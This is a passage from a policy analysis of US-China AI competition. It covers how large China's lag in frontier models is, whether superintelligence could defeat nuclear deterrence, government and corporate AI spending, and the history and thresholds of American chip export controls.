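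Graylin and Drexel both point out in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* (2026) that the American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. A lead in superintelligence might last longer. The United States never used its monopoly to stop the Soviet programme, but a government that thought superintelligence could end the rivalry for good might use its lead that way. Drexel accepts that some technological leads have brought lasting power, including Britain's in the industrial revolution, but he doubts that a lead in AI will, because Chinese companies are only months behind.

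The critics are more convincing about today's AI than about superintelligence. A country can now lead in models without leading in factories or weapons, partly because people still have to do the work that connects them. An AI that did nearly all cognitive work better than people could also design the robots and plan the factories, so a lead in models might spread to the other areas. How fast it spread would depend on physical work, where China has a head start. By Graylin's figures, China accounts for 54% of the world's industrial robot installations. The writer Dan Wang, quoted by the Lowy Institute, warns that China might do better than the United States once compute is no longer the main bottleneck.

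### Whether nuclear deterrents would survive

James Fearon, a political scientist who also contributed to the Perry World House collection, argues that even superintelligence would probably not let one country conquer a nuclear-armed rival. A nuclear power can destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares wars before 1945 to wrestling matches, which the stronger side tends to win. He compares nuclear crises to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A country made much richer by AI could still lose such an auction to an opponent that cared more about the outcome.

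To escape the threat of nuclear attack, the leader would have to destroy its rival's nuclear weapons before they could be used, or stop nearly all of them from arriving. If it had a 99% chance of destroying each of 200 weapons, and each attack succeeded or failed independently, its chance of destroying them all would be 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. The leader could not rehearse the attack under real conditions, and its rival could make the attack harder by using decoys or moving submarines into large lakes. The rival could also get around missile defence by smuggling bombs into the leader's country in advance, much as Ukraine smuggled attack drones deep into Russia.

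A cyberattack on the command system might disable every weapon at once, in which case the calculation above would not apply. Fearon answers that states can isolate these systems from outside networks, and that the damage would probably be temporary, so the attacker would still have to follow up with force. Rendall and colleagues are less confident, because a threat that is hard to imagine is not necessarily improbable. They add that even a mistaken fear of a disarming strike might make a state quick to fire in a crisis.

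Fearon also limits his claim. He thinks AI could help an attacker seize less vital territory, or help China disable American forces early in a war over Taiwan. Delaney asks whether China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, meaning that either the Communist Party would lose control of the country or China would stop being a great power. Nuclear weapons protect much better against the first outcome than the second. North Korea's government, for example, has survived for decades, but it does not set rules for other countries.

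### How far behind China is

According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and the best Chinese model has been seven months behind on average, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Epoch combines many benchmarks into one index of ability. For each day, it takes the best Chinese score and calculates how long ago the best American score was last at or below it, treating models within one point of each other as equal. The 14-month gap dates from May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023.

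These data end in December 2025, and the scores are imprecise. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scored about 145, but its confidence interval ran from 140 to 153, which includes the score of OpenAI's much newer GPT-5.2.

CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found a similar gap of about eight months when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. Its method comes from school exams. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the model solves the task with probability

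*p* = 1/(1 + exp(δ − θ)).

CAISI finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. CAISI then converts the abilities to a scale on which each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 12 times as high.

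DeepSeek's own results made its model look only about two months behind. Much of the difference comes from the choice of tests. The two models nearly tied on published maths problems, but on a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and DeepSeek 44%. CAISI's figure is more reliable because developers can't tune a model for a test they haven't seen, and CAISI committed to its tests before it saw the results. Even DeepSeek acknowledged a lag of three to six months in its technical paper, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

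Moonshot's Kimi K3 reopened the argument in July. It beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one evaluator's tests of building web pages and app interfaces, and Axios responded with *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), scaling01 counted results on 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published and found that K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. But K3 was still far behind at hacking, one of the most important tasks for security. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly worse than the latest frontier models.

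Other recent figures compare open-weight models with closed ones. This is a rough substitute for comparing Chinese models with American ones, because most leading Chinese models are open. Epoch AI estimates that open models have lagged by four months on average since January 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Graylin's estimate is lower, at two to three months, and Stanford's 2026 AI Index describes the gap as effectively closed, according to State of AI. The tests that developers could not prepare for suggest a larger gap, so four to eight months is a better estimate for 2026.

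### What narrows the gap and what widens it

Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Companies with less compute can try to invent better methods, or they can copy their rivals' methods or distil their models. Epoch thinks companies with more compute probably have the advantage in inventing better methods, because they can run more experiments and pay researchers more.

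Rivals can copy a leader's methods, but doing so takes months. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months. Several companies released their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. Even a company that understood a new method on the day of its release might need three months for a training run, while its rivals kept making progress. Published research and open-weight models also help both sides, since American companies can read Chinese papers and download Chinese models.

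Distillation helps followers more than leaders. DeepSeek distilled its R1 model by training smaller Qwen models on R1's outputs. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 84% on a maths benchmark, compared with R1's 97%, but only 34% on difficult science questions, compared with R1's 72%. Epoch tentatively concludes that distillation makes up for a several-fold shortage of compute, but probably not a tenfold one.

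By a rough calculation, if methods improve threefold a year, as in the earlier estimate of the American lead, a company with a tenth of the leader's compute would be about 25 months behind. If distillation made its compute four times as effective, the lag would fall to ten months. With methods improving tenfold a year, the lag would be 12 months without distillation and five with it. The Chinese models' seven-month lag is between the two figures with distillation, which suggests that copying explains much of why they are so close. The evidence is weak, though, because the fourfold figure is a guess and Alibaba and ByteDance have more compute than the smaller companies.

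Washington makes the same case more forcefully. The Decoder reports that Kratsios has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models. Graylin and China's commerce ministry both call distillation common practice, and Graylin adds that China educates about half of the world's AI researchers. Both sides could be right, because skilled researchers make better use of copied outputs.

Theft could close the gap much faster. Brundage cites reports that a hacker broke into OpenAI in 2023 and that a Chinese national stole trade secrets from Google. When he wrote in 2025, Anthropic had only recently claimed to be protected against sophisticated attackers who did not work for a state. Even so, a country that stole a model that can do research but had a tenth of the leader's chips could run only about a tenth as many copies of it, so its research would be slower than the leader's.

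American companies could widen the gap by keeping their best models private, since nobody can distil a model they can't use. Published estimates of the lag would not show this, because they compare released models. Automated research could also widen the gap, even if the difference in compute stayed the same, because a company can give its own AI researchers its best models before anyone else has them. In April 2026 Epoch AI called this effect perhaps noticeable but not yet game-changing, and expected it to grow within a few years. Zhipu's Tang Jie has said that the gap may already be "actually widening".

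### What seven months amounts to

METR reported in November 2026 that the length of the largely software-related tasks AI can handle was doubling about every 3.6 months. METR defines this length as the time a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. The best public models had reached up to 27 hours.

If a follower is *L* months behind and the length of tasks AI can handle doubles every *d* months, the leader can handle tasks 2^(*L*/*d*) times as long. With a seven-month lag and a doubling time of 3.6 months, that is about 3.9 times as long, so when the leader can handle 27-hour tasks, the follower can handle tasks of about 7 hours. If task length doubled only every seven months, the same lag would mean a twofold difference.

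| Follower's lag | Its task length if doubling takes 3.6 months | Its task length if doubling takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 12.5 hours | 18 hours |
| 7 months | 7 hours | 13.5 hours |
| 14 months | 1.8 hours | 6.8 hours |

The table shows that the same lag makes a bigger difference when growth is faster. It does not show how far behind Chinese models are on METR's tasks, because the seven-month figure comes from Epoch's separate tests. A model that handles tasks four times as long is also not four times as powerful. The two models might do equally well on a two-hour job, while on a 20-hour job the weaker one might fail, or its users might get the same result by splitting the work into shorter pieces and checking each one. An army would also want to know how many copies it could run and whether it could trust them.

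### What would settle the question

The most informative evidence would be how China's lag changes as AI takes over more of the research. If Chinese companies fell from seven months behind to ten and then 15, the American lead would be compounding. If the lag stayed at seven months while progress sped up, the difference in ability would still grow, but China would reach each level as long after the United States as before. A shrinking lag would suggest that copying was narrowing the gap faster than automated research was widening it. The figures for 2026 are mixed, with CAISI's eight months slightly above Epoch's long-run average and the British range for open models falling. AI's share of the research has grown only recently, so much of the effect may not show up until 2027. Evaluators with access to unreleased models could also measure the part of the gap that outsiders can't see.

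Hacking is an early test of whether a temporary lead in AI has military value. Graylin argues that such leads fade quickly, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon matched the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Mythos and was available to anyone. But both companies are American, so this example doesn't show how quickly China can catch up. In July, UK AISI and CAISI found that a Chinese model was still well behind in hacking. If China consistently takes longer to catch up in hacking than in other skills, the leading country has longer to use its advantage.

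Only a war could test whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power. The leading country would have to rely on its AI's forecast, and Fearon doubts that anyone could tell a good forecast of such an attack from a misleading one. A country might therefore have a decisive advantage but not dare to use it, and its rival, equally uncertain, might prepare for an attack that never comes.

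## What government spending shows about motives

If a government expects the first country with superintelligence to keep its advantage, it should be willing to spend a great deal to be first. Budgets are therefore a useful check on what leaders say about the race, because leaders can make speeches about it without spending money on it.

If fear of a rival drives a government's AI spending, the spending should rise soon after the rival makes progress, and officials should justify it by pointing to the rival. Most of the money should then go to frontier model training and secure computing power. If the spending is ordinary industrial policy, it should follow problems at home, such as a shortage or a slump, and pay for adoption, jobs and supply chains.

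What a government buys is better evidence of its motives than the reasons its officials give, because any American official who wants a bigger budget has a reason to mention China. Spending on supply chains is harder to interpret, since a government may subsidise a chip factory to create jobs or because it fears that a rival will cut off its supply. A government could fear a rival in this way without believing in superintelligence.

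### American chip subsidies

In the CHIPS Act of August 2022, Congress gave the Commerce Department $39 billion to subsidise chip factories and equipment, and $11 billion for research. By April 2026 the department had paid out $13.1 billion of the roughly $31.5 billion it had awarded to companies, according to GAO's *Semiconductors* (2026), an audit for Congress.

GAO traces the CHIPS Act programme to a global chip shortage that exposed weaknesses in the supply chain. Some members of Congress also wanted American factories to make the chips in American weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act*. The act became law before ChatGPT came out, so it was not a response to the present race.

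Some of the factories could eventually make AI chips, but none of the nine projects that Commerce added between August 2025 and July 2026 is for AI processors. USA Rare Earth received $277 million and a $1.3 billion loan for mining, metals and magnets, and Bosch received $225 million to make power semiconductors, which control electric current. China had restricted exports of rare earths in 2025, so some of these awards look like a response to China. They would help the United States survive a trade war but do little to help it train a better model.

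Commerce also cancelled research awards worth $7.8 billion of the $11 billion. GAO found that Commerce had no detailed plan for re-establishing the national research centre that the law requires, and warned that the country could remain reliant on others. A government that thought it was in a close technological race would have had good reason to keep the research going while it redesigned the programme.

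### Stakes in companies

The Trump administration has also started buying shares in companies. CFR's *Washington's Growing Portfolio* counts $26.7 billion of announced investments in 30 deals since January 2025, but this total is not a record of spending. *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* (Roytburg, 2026) found that nine quantum-computing deals are closer to outline terms than to signed contracts, and that the government publishes no consolidated list of what it owns.

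The largest stake is in Intel, where the government acquired 433.3 million shares for $8.9 billion in August 2025. By July 2026 they were worth $42 billion. Much of the $8.9 billion came from a CHIPS Act grant that the government in effect converted into shares, so adding the stake to the CHIPS total would count that money twice.

Analysts disagree about why the government took equity stakes. CSIS's *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies* presents them as an attempt to reduce reliance on supply chains anchored in China. The Next Web's *US government's Intel stake jumps 300% to $36B* argues that Trump disliked the act's conditions and converted the Intel grant into equity out of fiscal discipline.

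The terms of the Intel deal fit the second explanation better. The government took no board seat and dropped the production milestones that Intel had not yet reached. Intel's projects now count as complete once it has spent $7.865 billion on eligible costs. A government that urgently wanted advanced American chips would presumably have required Intel to produce them. The government did attach one security condition, which keeps about a third of the shares in escrow until Intel meets the milestones of a Pentagon chip programme.

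Trump has since looked into taking stakes in AI companies themselves. He says Americans should share in the gains, according to Hale's *'It would make 'em rich'* (2026). OpenAI has discussed giving the government a 5% stake, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026). Such a stake would give the government a financial reason to want OpenAI to grow quickly, regardless of what China did.

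### The Genesis Mission

The Energy Department's Genesis Mission shows the clearest mismatch between justification and use. The Trump administration's *Executive Order 14363* (2025) cites the technology race to justify the mission, but Zhang's *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026) gives its goal as doubling scientific productivity within a decade. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026) counts 297 projects in the first year. Better science could strengthen the United States against China, but it would be just as useful without that rivalry.

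Congress has been unenthusiastic about funding Genesis. Both chambers rejected a request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate committee's draft offers about $468 million for Genesis work across three offices, according to *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026). About 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion, and companies have pledged another $2.5 billion in computing power, access to models and other help. Darío Gil, who runs the programme, says funding limits what it can do. He denies reports that his office is diverting money from other research. If the reports are right, some of the spending on Genesis is not new money.

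### The Pentagon

Military spending is most consistent with fear of a rival. In 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field large numbers of cheap drones to counter China, according to Defense One (2026). In late 2025 the Pentagon made it part of a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. The group received $225.9 million in fiscal 2026, and the Pentagon wants $54.6 billion for it in fiscal 2027, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026).

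An increase of more than 240 times suggests alarm, but not necessarily about frontier AI. Much of the software that steers and coordinates drones is far simpler than a frontier model. Aerial drones also made up $9.4 billion of the $13.4 billion the Pentagon requested for AI and autonomy a year earlier, according to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Seeks $13.4 bn for AI and Autonomy FY 2026 Budget Request* (2025). The war in Ukraine had also shown armies what cheap drones could do, so China may not be the only reason the increase came when it did.

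The Pentagon's "AI Arsenal" is much closer to what a government would buy if it feared losing the AI race. *Pentagon Seeks Nearly $30B for AI Supercomputing Modernization* (Edwards, 2026) reports that it would provide $29.5 billion for AI supercomputing and secure computing infrastructure. A separate budget line, which may overlap with it, would provide $4.2 billion for "Sovereign AI Infrastructure", a programme that received no funding in the previous two years. If Congress approved the AI Arsenal in full, it would be the best evidence in any American budget that fear of a rival was driving spending on frontier computing, although the armed forces could use the machines to run existing models as well as to train new ones.

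These amounts are requests and may not be funded. Only $1 billion of the drone group's $54.6 billion is in the Pentagon's base budget, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail 55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026). The $4.2 billion depends entirely on reconciliation, a special procedure for passing budget bills, according to Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request*.

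| American programme | Announced or requested | Paid, enacted or committed | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHIPS Act factory subsidies | $39 billion appropriated, about $31.5 billion awarded | $13.1 billion paid by April 2026 | Chip factories, materials, packaging |
| Stakes in companies | $26.7 billion announced | No consolidated public record | Chips, minerals, quantum computing |
| Genesis Mission | $1.2 billion requested for the AI and quantum office | Over $5 billion committed by agencies | AI for science |
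| Autonomous warfare group | $54.6 billion requested for 2027 | $225.9 million in 2026 | Drones |
| AI Arsenal | $29.5 billion requested for 2027 | None yet under this request | Secure computing |

### What the companies spend

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent over $210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They had spent over $515 billion since January and expected to reach $720–740 billion by the end of the year. In 2025 they spent $410 billion (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion*).

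This spending includes data centres in other countries and some of Amazon's warehouses, so not all of it is for American AI. Even so, the four companies spent 16 times as much in three months as the CHIPS Act had paid out for factories in nearly four years. *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (Graham, 2026) reports that the Energy Department announced $159 million in October 2026 for a new round of Genesis projects. The four companies spent that much about every 100 minutes in the third quarter.

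Companies give investors commercial reasons for changing their plans. Microsoft reduced its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion because suppliers delivered data centre capacity late. Its finance chief had earlier attributed $25 billion of the budget to rising memory-chip prices. Companies have reasons to talk to investors about costs rather than geopolitics, but these explanations are specific and make sense without reference to China.

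Stargate is a corporate venture, but people often mistake it for a government programme because Trump announced it at the White House in January 2025. OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX said they would invest up to $500 billion in American data centres over four years. Of these founding investors, MGX had the closest ties to a government, that of Abu Dhabi. The US government offered help with permits and electricity but no federal money. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) lists Stargate beside permitting reform as a way the United States supports frontier development, which is fair as long as readers don't count the $500 billion as public spending.

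### China's funds and subsidies

Chinese companies invest much less in AI than American companies. JPMorganChase estimates AI capital spending in 2025 at $490 billion for American companies and $98 billion for Chinese companies. American companies also attracted 75% of the world's venture capital for AI, while Chinese companies attracted 5%. State money could therefore make up a larger share of AI investment in China than in the United States, but Beijing does not publish a total for its AI spending.

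China's biggest chip investment vehicle is the national chip fund. Beijing set up the first phase in 2014 and the second in 2019, so the American chip controls of October 2022 reinforced a policy that already existed. The third phase began in May 2024 with registered capital of 344 billion yuan, then about $47 billion, which the fund will invest over many years. Its focus on chips and chipmaking equipment is consistent with an effort to replace products that China can no longer buy.

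The fund is also a slow way to win a race. JPMorganChase's researchers expect a Chinese company to need at least a decade to compete with ASML, the Dutch maker of the most advanced lithography machines.

The state venture guidance fund has an even longer horizon. When officials announced it in March 2025, they hoped to attract nearly 1 trillion yuan (about $138 billion) over 20 years, much of it from local governments and private investors. It is meant for young companies in fields such as AI, quantum technology and energy storage. JPMorganChase also cites an $8 billion fund for early-stage AI projects, which is as much as the four American companies spend in three and a half days.

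Most support is local, as CSIS found, and it often goes to computing. In July 2025 Shanghai offered companies 600 million yuan in vouchers for computing power. In November the *Financial Times* reported that some provinces were cutting electricity bills for data centres that used Chinese chips. Requiring Chinese chips makes more sense if the aim is independence from Nvidia than if it is to train the best model as soon as possible.

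Local officials have also built too many data centres. JPMorganChase cites estimates that as many as 80% of China's data centres may be sitting idle. That looks more like officials competing for growth than a state pooling its computing power for a few huge training runs. It also supports the claim by Kulacki's Chinese academic that AGI was not driving local governments' investment decisions.

Cheap power is a subsidy that no AI budget includes. In late 2025, electricity cost an average of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour in China and 18 cents in the United States. China's state-owned utilities also often absorb the cost when energy prices surge. At those average prices, a one-gigawatt data centre running all year would pay almost $900 million less in China. The actual difference is often smaller because companies build where power is cheap, such as around Dallas, where it costs 6 to 8 cents.

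China's AI Plus programme has adoption targets but no single published budget. The government's August 2025 plan aims for smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027. Ministries and local governments pay for much of this from their own funds, so outsiders can't calculate the total. But the purpose of AI Plus is clearer than that of any other Chinese programme, and it closely matches ordinary industrial policy.

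### What other governments are buying

Other governments have announced large sums too, but most of the largest include private money or cover chips and other industries as well as AI.

| Government | Announced | Value at the time | Whose money |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | €20 billion for AI gigafactories, February 2025 | $21 billion | Public and private |
| France | €109 billion for AI, February 2025 | $112 billion | Mostly private and foreign |
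| United Kingdom | £2 billion for its AI plan, June 2025 | $2.7 billion | Public |
| India | 104 billion rupees over five years, March 2024 | $1.25 billion | Mostly public |
| Japan | 10 trillion yen for chips and AI by 2030, November 2024 | $65 billion | Public support, including loan guarantees |
| South Korea | 150 trillion won over five years for AI, chips and other industries, September 2025 | $108 billion | Public and private |

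The European Union comes closest to seeking the frontier. The European Commission wants each gigafactory to have about 100,000 advanced AI chips, enough for the largest training run in Barnett's estimate. The Commission wants European companies and scientists to be able to train very large models without relying on American cloud providers. But most of the chips would probably come from Nvidia, and €20 billion is about what the four American companies spend in nine days.

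France also talks about independence, but much of its AI funding comes from abroad, including €30–50 billion promised by the United Arab Emirates. Britain set aside up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit to support British companies. Three months later it welcomed £31 billion of promised investment from American technology companies. Both countries will gain data centres, though foreign owners could still decide what runs in many of them.

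The Gulf states have the money to attempt more, but have mostly used it to secure a place in America's supply chain. In May 2025 the Emirates and the United States announced a five-gigawatt data centre campus in Abu Dhabi, with OpenAI and Nvidia among the partners in its first stage. The project depends on American export licences. G42, the Emirati company building it, had already agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems. JPMorganChase notes that Gulf investment in AI has generally favoured American companies.

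India's programme is tiny by comparison and pays for shared computing power, local-language models and training. Most of this spending supports adoption, and some of it guards against dependence on the United States or China. Japan already leads in several of the chemicals and materials that chipmakers need, and it is supporting Rapidus, a company that hopes to make advanced chips. If Rapidus succeeds, both American companies and their rivals will depend more on Japan.

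South Korea has been unusually explicit about its ambitions. In August 2025 it chose five teams to build national models and set a target of 95% of the performance of the world's leading ones. This target suggests that the government wants Korean companies and ministries to have a dependable alternative, since a model 95% as good would be of little use if it expected the winner to take everything. South Korea's strength in memory chips also gives it influence over foreign AI companies that it would not get from a model alone.

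None of these governments is spending enough to overtake the American companies. Their budgets are consistent with a desire for bargaining power. Middle powers could also try to increase their influence through diplomacy.

### Whether permission counts as spending

Private capital pays for most American AI investment, so the government's fear of China can't directly explain most of it. But that fear could still influence policy, because a government doesn't need to pay for what investors will fund. It can help by approving power plants faster and holding off on regulation.

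This reply is strong because small percentage changes in private spending are large compared with public budgets. If government help allowed the four companies to invest 10% more in 2026, the extra $73 billion would exceed the $50 billion that the CHIPS Act gave the Commerce Department for factories and research. Governments can also act on fear through rules, which would not appear in a budget for AI research. According to JPMorganChase, Biden's officials concentrated on restricting China's access to technology because they worried that a Chinese lead in AGI would be irreversible. Similarly, when Meta bought Manus, a start-up that had moved from China to Singapore, Beijing barred the start-up's founders from leaving China and ordered the companies to undo the sale.

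But governments also have an economic reason to want the investment. Excluding data centres and related equipment and software, the American economy grew by only 0.1% in the first half of 2025, according to CSIS. Almost any president would try to keep that investment coming, with or without a Chinese competitor. American companies would also have kept building to compete with one another. Strategic fear can therefore explain only the extra investment that government help produces, and the government has other motives for helping too.

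The spending record is therefore much better evidence that the two governments fear dependence than that they are racing to superintelligence. Washington pays for magnets and chip factories, and Beijing pays for chipmaking equipment, because each has seen the other restrict exports. The Pentagon's computing request is the main exception, and Congress could still turn it down.

A fall in private investment would be a harder test of how much Washington fears losing to China. AI spending still exceeds revenue in both countries, so investors could cut their funding. Washington might then rescue the industry to protect jobs and share prices, much as it rescued the banks in 2008. It would be far stronger evidence of fear if Washington paid for the next frontier training run but let the less strategic parts of the industry shrink.

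## What export controls have done to the competition

Export controls are the United States' main tool for holding back Chinese AI, and they take up very little of the federal budget. They require exporters to get a government licence before sending listed goods, software or technology abroad. Since October 2022, the United States has used them to limit which AI chips China can buy and which machines it can use to make its own. The controls may have both slowed Chinese AI and pushed China to make its own chips sooner. Either effect might help or hurt the chances of an agreement.

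### Licences, foundries and tools

An American company that wants to export a restricted chip must apply for a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department. BIS considers what the chip can do, where it is going, who will use it and for what. For some destinations it starts from a "presumption of denial" and rejects nearly every application, while for others it judges each application on its merits. BIS also keeps an Entity List of companies, including Huawei, that exporters need a licence to supply with most American technology.

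Most advanced chips come from Taiwan, where American law would not normally apply, but the factories there depend on American equipment and software. Under the foreign direct product rule, American export law covers certain products made abroad with that technology if they are bound for certain countries, buyers or uses. The United States uses the rule to stop the Taiwanese foundry TSMC from making advanced AI chips for Chinese companies, though most of what TSMC makes is unaffected.

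The rule works only if the foundry knows who its real customer is. In 2024 TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, after a processor it had made for Sophgo was found inside a Huawei AI chip. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei. Foundries must now presume that an advanced chip is restricted unless they can show otherwise.

Controls on chipmaking tools limit which chips China can make for itself. The best chips require extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and it has never shipped one to China. Chinese factories use older machines that have to print some layers several times, which costs more and produces more faulty chips. The Netherlands and Japan began restricting some older tools in 2023, but their rules still don't fully match the American ones. Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect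 access* that bills in the Senate would compel both countries to match the American rules.

### Which chips pass the test

BIS sorts chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP), a measure it adopted in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The formula is

TPP = 2 × *M* × *b*

where *M* is the number of multiply-and-add steps the chip can do each second, in trillions, and *b* is the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The 2 counts each step as two operations. Data sheets already count both, so the quick method is to multiply the listed speed by the bit length. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

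Nvidia's H200 does 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. It is half as fast on 16-bit numbers, so the TPP is the same. The official measure excludes the higher speed Nvidia also advertises, 3,958 trillion, which assumes that half the numbers are zeros the chip can skip. Anyone who used that speed would get a TPP of about 31,700 and wrongly conclude that the H200 was too powerful to qualify.

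Since January 2026, BIS has reviewed applications to sell a chip to China case by case if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth, the speed at which it can read stored data, is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The table uses the chips' widely published specifications.

| Chip | 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Within both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
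| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Yes |
| H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes |
| B200 | 4,500 | 36,000 | 8,000 | No, it exceeds both |

BIS gives the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of chips that qualify. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, so BIS probably set the limit to fit chips it had already decided to allow.

Memory bandwidth is important for running a finished model because the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory for each word of an answer, and it spends much of its time waiting for them. The H200 has 6.7 times the H20's TPP but only 1.2 times its memory bandwidth. The H20 is therefore a poor chip for training but a fairly good one for serving customers, which is why Chinese companies wanted it and why people in Washington disagreed about it.

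### From the first controls to the H20

The October 2022 rules restricted chips that were both fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which had slower connections than the H100 but the same total processing performance (TPP), and sold it to China legally. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

A year later BIS dropped the test of connection speed, so the H800 needed a licence too. It also began requiring licences for exports to companies outside China with Chinese parents. Nvidia then designed the H20, whose TPP of 2,368 is just below one of the new thresholds, 2,400.

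In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted more chipmaking tools and the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and widened the foreign direct product rule (*Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing*).

Biden's officials then tried to regulate AI chip sales worldwide. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, came out days before Biden left office. It would have sorted countries into tiers, with close allies free to buy chips and most others subject to limits. It would also have placed export controls on the trained parameters of the most advanced closed models. Chip companies and several friendly governments protested. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule.

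In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 chip to China, which in effect stopped sales. In July it reversed the decision as part of a deal with China on rare earths, and in August it arranged to take 15% of the revenue from those sales. By then Beijing was discouraging Chinese companies from buying the chip.

### The H200 decision

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that approved customers in China could buy the H200, with the US government taking 25% of the sales. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees the Bureau of Industry and Security, made the argument for having the largest ecosystem, saying the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", according to the bureau's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026).

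The rule followed on 15 January 2026, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). It attaches several conditions to each sale:

- The sale must not delay any American customer's order or take up factory capacity that American customers need.
- China's total purchases of a chip can't exceed half of what American customers have bought.
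- The buyer must keep military and intelligence users off the chips, including users who connect remotely.
- An independent American laboratory must test a sample of every shipment in the United States.

The volume limit is generous. For every million H200s that American customers had bought, Nvidia could apply to send 500,000 to China. Epoch AI counted 15 million H100 equivalents worldwide, and if China has a tenth of them, it has about 1.5 million. The H200 has the same total processing performance (TPP) as the H100, so another 500,000 would increase China's total by a third.

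In practice China has bought few or no H200s, because Beijing told companies to avoid the chip. The concession had lasted less than a year when Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said on 17 November 2026 that the company would stop shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China, according to Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026).

### Subsidiaries, and two American models

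The collapse of the AI Diffusion Rule left exporters unsure whether some older rules still applied, including the licence requirement for the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. On 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* that this requirement had applied since November 2023. But it told legitimate data centre operators that they could keep using the chips they had, at least for now.

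Less than two weeks later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and Anthropic restored them on 1 July, according to Lawfare. Controls meant to preserve the American lead had kept a leading American company's best models off the market for 19 days. The episode also showed that the government can use export law to block a domestic release. Amodei wants Congress to create that power through a safety law, which would give companies clearer notice. BIS has since deleted the AI Diffusion Rule's category for trained models, which had at least told developers what kind of model would need a licence.

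### Renting instead of buying

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could usually rent American chips that they could not buy. BIS advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that supplying computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Malaysian data centre could therefore buy chips and let a Chinese company train models on them. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly used this arrangement in Southeast Asia.

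The Bureau of Industry and Security moved to end this on 16 November with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Anyone supplying advanced chips to a data centre now needs a licence if they know it will provide a large amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other places under an American arms embargo, or to their subsidiaries. The requirement applies wherever the data centre is, and even if it takes on such customers after buying the chips. Officials will judge each application on its merits.

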